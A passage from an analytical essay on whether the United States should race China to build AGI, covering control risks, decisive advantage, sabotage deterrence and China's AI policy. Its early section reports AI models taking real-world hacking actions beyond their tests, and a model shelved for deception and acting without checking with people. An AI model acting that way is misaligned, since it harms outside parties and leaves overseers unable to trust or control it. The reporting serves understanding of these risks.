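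That margin may already be shrinking. METR's second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

The hope of studying AGI safely in a sealed laboratory also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had set them up wrongly, and the models were online. Anthropic discovered one case, from January, only in August because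 its first search had missed some records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In these cases, people had left the laboratory open by mistake, so no model had to get past any safeguards. A developer who plans to contain AGI is relying on nobody ever making such a mistake, and on somebody noticing quickly if they do.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The models in all of these tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the results don't show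 how they would behave for ordinary customers. But such safeguards are a poor substitute for a model that wouldn't attack strangers' computers even without them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Tegmark had warned of AI that behaves well in conversation but has the wrong goals. The incidents are milder than that, since the models seem to have pursued their assigned task much too hard, but companies have clearly not solved the problem he described.

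This evidence suggests that Amodei's plan depends on getting the extra time he wants. It doesn't prove that control is impossible, and researchers can now study the failures they found.

### Does competition make developers careless?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

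This is also some evidence against Tegmark's argument that a company in a close race will release the model and hope for the best. OpenAI gave up a launch while it was competing hard with Anthropic and Google. Commercial pressure did not make the company ignore what its tests found, though a cynic might say it would have shelved the model anyway because an assistant that lies about its work is a bad product.

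The same episode supports Tegmark's argument about control. After years of work on alignment, one of the world's best-funded laboratories trained a leading model and found it too deceptive to sell. The model was also meant to be much better at working without human help, which is when deception matters most. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had already launched three other models that month and describes its pace as "breakneck". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so the delay lasted some weeks, far less than the pause of a year or more that Amodei hopes for.

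There are clearer signs that rivalry weakens safety rules. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the list and Amodei's reply. One complaint concerned the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. In that version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance that the risk was under control. Calvin also quoted the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

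A race makes a promise to stop alone hard to keep, so Tegmark would have expected a company to abandon it. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He answered the list with his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business. It had delayed its Mythos model, put strong safeguards against biological weapons on its products and supported a Californian safety law unpopular in the industry. He believes that a leading company can get the others to raise their standards to match its own, which he calls a "race to the top".

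Both men have a point. Competition has not kept Anthropic from spending money on safety, but it has made the company unwilling to promise to stop development while others continue. Stopping matters most in Tegmark's scenario. Amodei himself wrote in September that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the incentives and concludes that companies should not be the ones to set the pace.

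Competition also limits what outsiders can check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access and let them state their main conclusions freely. But it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This precaution is sensible if faster rivals are dangerous, and it also protects Anthropic's business, but it prevents other researchers from examining the evidence. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a trial assessment of the risks from their internal AI agents, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

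Nobody has measured how much a race adds to the chance of losing control, so nobody knows whether the real figures are above or below the thresholds in the example. Nearly all the evidence comes from American companies competing with one another. It shows that rivalry can weaken commitments to safety, but not that rivalry with China has done so. An agreement with China would leave OpenAI and Anthropic racing each other unless the US government also set binding rules at home. The government could set those rules without an agreement, and they would still slow the race between American companies. Supporters of racing worry that China would then overtake the United States.

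## What would the winner gain, and what might the loser do?

Racing looks much more sensible if the winner keeps control of its AGI, but several writers think it would still be a mistake. They doubt that the winner would gain lasting power over its rivals, and they worry about what a country would do if it saw it was about to lose.

### How a lead could become decisive

A lead counts as a decisive strategic advantage only if it lasts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that the holder of such an advantage can get its way "across all levers of power" indefinitely. A lead of a few months wouldn't normally give anyone that ability, so the lead has to grow.

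*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives illustrative numbers for the process Aschenbrenner described, in which AI builds better AI. In its example, a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this speeds up overall progress only tenfold, the company gets through a decade of AI development in a year. A rival that reaches the same point six months later is by then about five years behind, measured at the old pace.

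The leader can then use its AI to develop weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, the leader might have far better drones, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy its rival's power grid and other infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. At the higher level, which they call a strategic monopoly, the rival could no longer retaliate. The leader might disarm it, as Aschenbrenner imagined, or shoot down whatever missiles survived a first strike. Only the higher level fits Patell and Guest's definition.

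### Why a lead might not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single improvement in AI would be decisive. If AI progress were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country could therefore avoid being dominated without winning the race, as long as it stayed fairly close.

It can train its models on the outputs of better ones, or steal a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, on which only the fifth would keep out a determined and well-funded government. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025 and thought that none could reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. (A thief would still need the skill and the compute to use the model.)

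New weapons also take time to build and put to use. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon imagines that AGI designs a brilliant swarm of drones. Somebody still has to build the factories, and then an army whose parts want different things has to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. Automation could shorten this process, but probably not to weeks.

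Fearon's main argument is that a country trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons in one attempt, without a rehearsal. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence might not protect the attacker, because a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

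North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon says that nuclear weapons have turned great-power conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may outbid a stronger one. On this view, an economy ten times larger would not let the United States conquer China.

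This argument is convincing for AI that is somewhat better than people, but less so for superintelligence. Fearon admits he isn't sure what anyone could do if AGI learned to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He also doubts that it is useful to try to define something we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

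A decisive advantage seems possible, but a government would be unwise to count on one. It would most likely come from a very rapid improvement in AI. People are also most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that quickly.

### "Then what?"

The essayist Gwern Branwen grants that the United States would probably win a race to AGI, partly because it might be the only country racing. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* he asks what it would do next. China's leaders would see that AGI was possible, declare an emergency and start a crash programme, using whatever they could copy or steal. The United States would have a year, or two at most, to use its millions of AGIs.

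Gwern suggests that the United States might hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, bomb them, or buy China off with a share of the technology. It might also do nothing, enjoy a year of economic growth above 10%, and watch China catch up. He argues that asking the AGIs for a better idea is not a plan if their workable ideas are the ones people have already refused to carry out.

He compares this with 1945. The United States started building the atomic bomb to get it before Hitler did, and kept working on it after it was clear that Germany had no serious rival project. Bombing Moscow, as John von Neumann advised, might in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but the government was never going to do it. The monopoly lasted four years. Katzke and Futerman (2025) note in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* that the arms race that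 followed brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

Supporters of racing could answer that China would never catch up, because the leader's AI would keep widening the gap. That may be true, but it assumes that AI would improve rapidly, which is also what makes it hardest to control.

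Aschenbrenner and Amodei would use the lead to offer China a deal. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's version assumes China would not attack before the Americans had superintelligence. The plan then requires that China accept American terms, or that the United States be able to disarm it and overthrow its government with bearable losses. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use its lead to set up a safety regime, since it has shown little concern about alignment.

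More modestly, the winner could spend its year in the lead learning to control AGI and then give China the method. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have hurt Americans too. I find this the most attractive use of a lead, but Rendall and his co-authors point out that a country can do alignment research and share it without racing.

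The United States could also keep its lead and promise not to use it to destroy any other country's independence. Patell and Guest examine how it might make that promise believable and find two problems. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks severe today might be trivial to a country made vastly richer and stronger by AI. And the people in charge may change, or may change their minds once they could dominate the world. An aggressive government would make the same promise and wait until it was strong enough to break it.

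They are more hopeful if China is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would abuse the advantage. Some reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules their models follow.

Gwern's challenge is hardest to answer for people who want the United States to win but would neither use force afterwards nor offer China a deal it could trust.

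### Why a rival might attack first

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two of the race camp's premises for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. The paper argues that racing is extremely dangerous if both are true.

If an American project could make China's nuclear weapons useless, China's leaders would have as much reason to stop it as Americans have to finish it, and more reason the more America stood to gain. They would hear Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" as a threat. China might attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war small. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards its nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone.

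Good security doesn't solve this problem. If Chinese spies can steal American research, China keeps up and the United States gains no decisive lead. If they can't, China has more reason to attack. Moving the whole project to one secure site would also give China a single target.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to hurry.
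- The United States hides how far it has got. That is unlikely, because a project of this size needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. The race must then be very close, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

I think they leave out a fourth possibility, that China sees the danger but is too afraid of American retaliation to attack. Rendall and his co-authors take this possibility more seriously. Their October 2026 paper describes three risks the United States would face in a race: China might overtake it, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI. They are cautious about the risk of war because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

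But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. War could already start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Leaders are less likely to fight over superintelligence if they don't take it seriously, but that is less reassuring now that an American president says whoever wins the race wins everything.

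A government could also attack because of a false belief. In the collection by Kreps and her co-authors, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. Saying that private companies are doing the work would not help Washington much. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power.

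War could also start by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that drones could destroy command systems before anyone could react, and that better intelligence would make nuclear weapons easier to find. Countries that feared losing their weapons might keep them ready to launch at the slightest warning. Rendall and his co-authors add that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

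Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the most dangerous time is a long, confusing period before AGI, when governments are likely to misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, thinks haste itself is the danger because it leads to carelessness. Kreps may be right about confusion, but her solution depends on openness, and competitors have strong reasons to keep secrets.

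### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman also ask who would control an American system that won the race. The controller might be one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. Like Amodei, they fear that whoever controlled the system could use it to seize power in the United States. A safe system would therefore need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and a secret, hurried project is a bad place to work out what those principles should be.

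They also suggest that superintelligence may be incompatible with democracy. They don't establish that, since a country might divide control of it among several institutions. But the danger of a coup doesn't depend on a decisive advantage over China. The plotters would have to overcome only their own country's courts, police and army, and nuclear deterrence would not protect Americans from a coup.

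### Adding up the case against racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, combines several of these arguments. It makes six main claims:

1. **Alignment would remove only one of several catastrophic risks.** By a catastrophe they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Even with aligned AGI, someone could misuse it, a rival could start a war, repeated shocks could cause societies to collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to AI.
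2. **Societies need time.** Faster AI research does little to speed up the passing of laws or the negotiation of treaties.
3. **Safety research depends on being able to stop.** A test that finds a dangerous model is of little use to a developer that can't afford to pause. And if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation.
4. **The prize may be smaller than it looks**, because a decisive advantage is hard to get.
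5. **Racing encourages the rival to race**, partly by convincing it that mutual restraint is impossible.
6. **Countries have alternatives**, namely cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

They show the effect by changing the race camp's prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. The table gives one country's points.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
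| The race camp's view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is riskier | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The prize is smaller | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back: equally good if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Holding back is better only in the last row, and only if the rival also holds back, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether cooperation is really possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think nobody is in that position.

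The case against racing could have been stronger. If AGI gives no decisive advantage, a country that holds back while its rival races can catch up later, so its score should be higher than 0. If that score were above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a racing rival.

Katzke and Futerman also end with a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative scores are 10 if both countries hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. They conclude that even imperfect checks on compliance could be enough.

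They also give an example that favours racing. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. Leaders who consider the two outcomes equally bad will build it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this reasoning. They write that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test, while officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10%.

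### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. The paper rejects an American Manhattan Project for AI because China could see it by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed. It also rejects a voluntary pause because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and neither side could be sure the other had stopped.

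The proposed alternative is deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each government expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them with AI, so none makes the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. A worried government would start with spying. It could then secretly corrupt a rival's training run so that the model turned out badly, launch open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally fire missiles at them.

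Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the world, because sabotage is much easier than defence. Putting a giant data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. They still want governments to make the stalemate safer by stating which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs ordinary chatbots. They expect the stalemate to provide extra time but not to last for decades.

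MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, because ordinary deterrence may fail afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why with a formal model of a country considering a nuclear first strike. The attack succeeds with probability π and gains the country V, or fails and brings destruction D. The country loses I either way. The attack breaks even when V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π, so the more destructive nuclear war is, the larger the gain must be to justify an attack.

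In the model's AGI race, D drops out because the loser cannot retaliate and waiting does nothing to prevent a disaster, as in the earlier payoff example with a fixed risk. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race even more. This result depends on the winner dominating completely. If Fearon is right that the loser keeps a usable nuclear arsenal, the comparison with the nuclear standoff looks much less bleak.

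MAIM has many critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who called their reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms may eventually let developers do without giant data centres, which would leave nothing obvious to attack. AI may also become so good at protecting computer systems that hacking stops working. Governments would then have only missiles left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in one building could start a nuclear war. Deterrence also fails if one side doesn't know, or doesn't believe, that the other will attack. And countries might train AI to seek power over their rivals, which could make the AI harder to control.

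Governments would also have to recognise when ordinary AI development had become a bid for dominance, which would be difficult. AI is gradually taking over AI research inside companies that also sell chatbots, and even METR, with its unusual access, was unsure how far this had gone at Anthropic. A foreign spy agency would probably know less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time for an agreement, so they don't reject it, but they are unsure whether it would do more good than harm.

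### What depends on AGI being decisive?

The argument that the United States must win almost regardless of the consequences and the fear that a Chinese victory would be permanent both depend on AGI giving the winner decisive power. If it doesn't, the country in second place loses money and influence but can still defend itself and catch up. That prospect is a good reason to compete, but not to accept a 10% chance of catastrophe.

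Preventive attack and sabotage require only that leaders believe AGI will be decisive. If they are wrong, they could fight a war over an advantage that doesn't exist. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree greatly about how likely such a war is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among the most worried.

Other dangers remain whether or not anyone gains a decisive advantage. A system that nobody controls could kill many people without being able to conquer China, and a small group could use AGI to seize power at home. Fearon thinks the most worrying effect on national security would be terrorists with better biological and chemical weapons.

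Katzke and Futerman's argument creates a dilemma for supporters of racing. If AGI is decisive, racing towards it may provoke a war, and if it isn't, the main reason for racing disappears. They could reply that AGI would give a large but temporary advantage, enough to be worth having but not enough to provoke China to attack. Anthropic's view that the contest has no finish line is close to this. But someone who takes this position can no longer argue that coming second would mean permanent defeat, and should be willing to give up some of the lead for safety.

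## Is China racing to build AGI?

The American case for racing assumes that China is already racing or soon will be. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America ought to slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many who made this argument first admitted that they were not experts on China, so he interviewed a dozen people who were.

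Answers differ partly because "China" can mean the government or the companies. The government might care little about AGI while DeepSeek works hard to build it. How good Chinese models are is a separate question.

### What the government has asked for

China's biggest AI policy of recent years is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, whose name refers to combining AI with manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that Xi Jinping thinks AI will help a huge number of industries. Americans ask whether each new result means AGI is close. Sheehan thinks China's leaders don't start by assuming that it is, although AI is now the technology they care about most.

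The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, has the same emphasis. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, examines all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI. Planners want China to secure its own chips, computing power, software and data, and then to use AI to raise productivity across the economy. Much of the plan's wording on AI comes almost unchanged from AI+.

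The plan does mention AGI, with a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Trivium, a consultancy, takes the word "explore" as a hedge and thinks Beijing may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. Concordia reads the phrase as setting no near-term deadline and showing no confidence in any one route. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

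Even that half-sentence may mean less than its English translation suggests. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* is also the ordinary word for "general-purpose". An official who uses the full term may mean a system that can do many kinds of task, not necessarily one that matches people at most of them.

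Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has written about AI races since 2018, makes the fullest argument that the race is an American narrative. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he finds little evidence that the Chinese government is in an all-out race to AGI or superintelligence. He thinks the belief that China is racing is dangerous because it discourages regulation and cooperation and could cause such a race.

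China's chip policy suggests that its government is not racing to build AGI. Beijing restricts imports of American chips, and a government in a race would be unlikely to slow its own developers this way. Moonshot AI got around both Chinese import controls and American export controls to obtain the Nvidia Blackwell chips it used to train its model Kimi K3, according to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. It also rented time on foreign clouds. If the government had pooled the country's compute in one project, a leading company would not be looking for chips abroad. Import controls make more sense for a government that expects a long contest and wants its own chip industry.

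The United States appears to spend far more on AI than China. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives private investment in AI as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The ratio exaggerates the difference in effort because it leaves out state money, but no plausible correction would make China the bigger spender.

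### Could Beijing want dominance without an AGI race?

A government that stresses adoption may still be very ambitious. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* describes an "all-in embrace" of a technology that Beijing regards as unlike any other. VandeHei (2026) argues in *Inside China's mind on AI* that China is fighting for supremacy differently, by spreading AI through the whole economy in forms that officials can monitor and steer. On this view, tight control at home is compatible with dominance abroad.

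China may also be heading for AGI by a route that Americans overlook. *China's Embodied AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, documents state support for "embodied" AI, meaning robots, drones and other machines that act in the physical world. Chinese researchers see it partly as a path to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, says they tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly from physical experience, while Americans imagine software rapidly rewriting itself. She suspects each country favours the future that suits its strengths. China has few advanced chips but many robot makers, and it installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Americans who look only for giant data centres could therefore underestimate China's progress.

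This is good evidence of ambition but weaker evidence of a race. A country that expects AGI to come gradually out of its factories has less reason to hurry or skip safety work than one that expects an intelligence explosion next year.

Beijing may be starting to take the faster possibility seriously. On 16 November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk in a publication this authoritative. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

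Both sides can find support in it. Leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion have a new reason to want limits on AI, one they didn't have when they thought of it as a better machine tool. They also have a reason to want to build AGI first. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that China would start racing once its leaders understood what AGI meant, and this is the first sign that some of them might understand.

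### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors so at a closed meeting in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript, and Moonshot names AGI as a goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective. In September 2025, he described superintelligence as the step after AGI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea".

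Some of these remarks were pitches to shareholders, who like to hear about AGI. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January to about $65 billion in July, though its revenue the year before was only $105 million. But American companies also raise money by talking about AGI, and few people now doubt that they intend to build it.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most analysts believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. He describes them as fast followers that expect the Americans to do the hard work on alignment and security and plan to copy the results. If he is right, a Chinese company that took the lead would be unlikely to have its own safety methods ready.

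Jacquesthibs has the impression that many of these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception. Still, the distinction could explain why a company would pursue AGI eagerly but worry little about losing control of it.

### How many months behind is China?

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Since 2023 the gap has averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

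Epoch's index puts the capability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. A model of capability *C* should score about 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) on a test of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score about 50%. Because the index fits all the results together, success on a hard test counts for more than another high score on an easy one.

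In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), using a similar method, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February.

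Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of web programming. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported his view.

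Broader measures did not support this. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated a gap of under two months using an index that gives heavy weight to everyday coding and office tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months using Epoch's index. On Epoch's hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put the gap at four months or more, with six as the best guess.

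Public tests probably overstate the abilities of Chinese models, because developers can train for those tests, deliberately or not. On one set of public competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, which developers couldn't train for, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The gap is also wider in some dangerous abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, on 41 flaws in browser software, the strongest models found a way to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

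| Chinese model | Released | Estimated gap | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Spring 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |

American companies have released much stronger models since July. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap between American and Chinese models might reach nine months. A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is about six months, with a plausible range of four to nine. These figures compare public models, and the leading American laboratories have better ones they have not released.

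A gap that stays the same in months can still grow in practice. Mowshowitz says that "the months are denser now", so six months covers more progress than it did in 2024. Compute matters too, because a Chinese laboratory with an equally good model but far fewer chips could run fewer copies of it, and so would get less AI help with its research.

### What the November chip rule changes

Earlier American controls mostly limited where chips could go, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best processors could still rent them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences when Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips overseas.

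*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) describes the possible effects, citing people familiar with the companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned a November release for GLM-5.5, which is about four times the size of its current model. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

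Longer intervals between releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were no further behind at release. Suppose a Chinese company's models are always six months behind American models at release, and American models improve steadily. If the company releases a model every six months, it is between 6 and 12 months behind, or 9 on average. If it releases one every 12 months, it is between 6 and 18 months behind, or 12 on average. A country with several laboratories has a smaller average gap, because the laboratories release models at different times.

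Z.ai's delay began before the rule took effect, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers have come to rely on distillation to make up for their lack of chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats losing access to chips and distillation at the same time as a threat to the companies' whole way of working.

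This is good news for those who favour racing China, and the argument for export controls looks stronger than it did when Kimi K3 appeared. But the forecasts rely on a few unnamed sources and a rule that is only weeks old. Chinese companies have found ways round every previous set of controls, and the US government can still grant licences.

### Has American racing made China race?

Tegmark expects a Western race to start a Chinese one, and Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that even talk of a race could do so. Showing that this had happened would require evidence of a Chinese effort aimed at AGI, not just at better factories, that began after an American move. It would also require evidence that Chinese officials acted because of that move, since China might have begun the same effort simply because AI had started to work and make money.

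The record so far doesn't show that China is racing to build AGI. Beijing launched AI+ a month after the White House published its plan for "Winning the Race", but AI+ is about adopting AI. China's Five-Year Plan, which has half a sentence on AGI, came out 16 months after the U.S.-China Commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. China could have a secret programme, though the data centres would be hard to hide. DeepSeek, however, has aimed to build AGI since it was founded in 2023, before Washington took up the idea.

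Chip controls probably did more, because they gave Beijing an urgent reason to make its own chips. The new plan allows "extraordinary measures" for technological self-reliance. But China wanted its own chip industry well before Washington restricted AI chips in 2022, so the controls strengthened an existing policy. They also led to a race in chips, which is not yet a race to AGI.

American progress has clearly influenced Chinese companies, regardless of what American politicians say about winning. If those companies are fast followers, they pursue the same advances as OpenAI and Anthropic, and use American models to do it. That supports a weaker version of the prophecy, in which China speeds up because America does.

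China may still start racing to build AGI if its leaders, who are just beginning to think about an intelligence explosion, believe Trump's talk of a winner-take-all race.

### If the United States paused

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that Beijing is not racing to AGI, there is one less argument for an American race today. But that would not show that China would hold back if the United States stopped.

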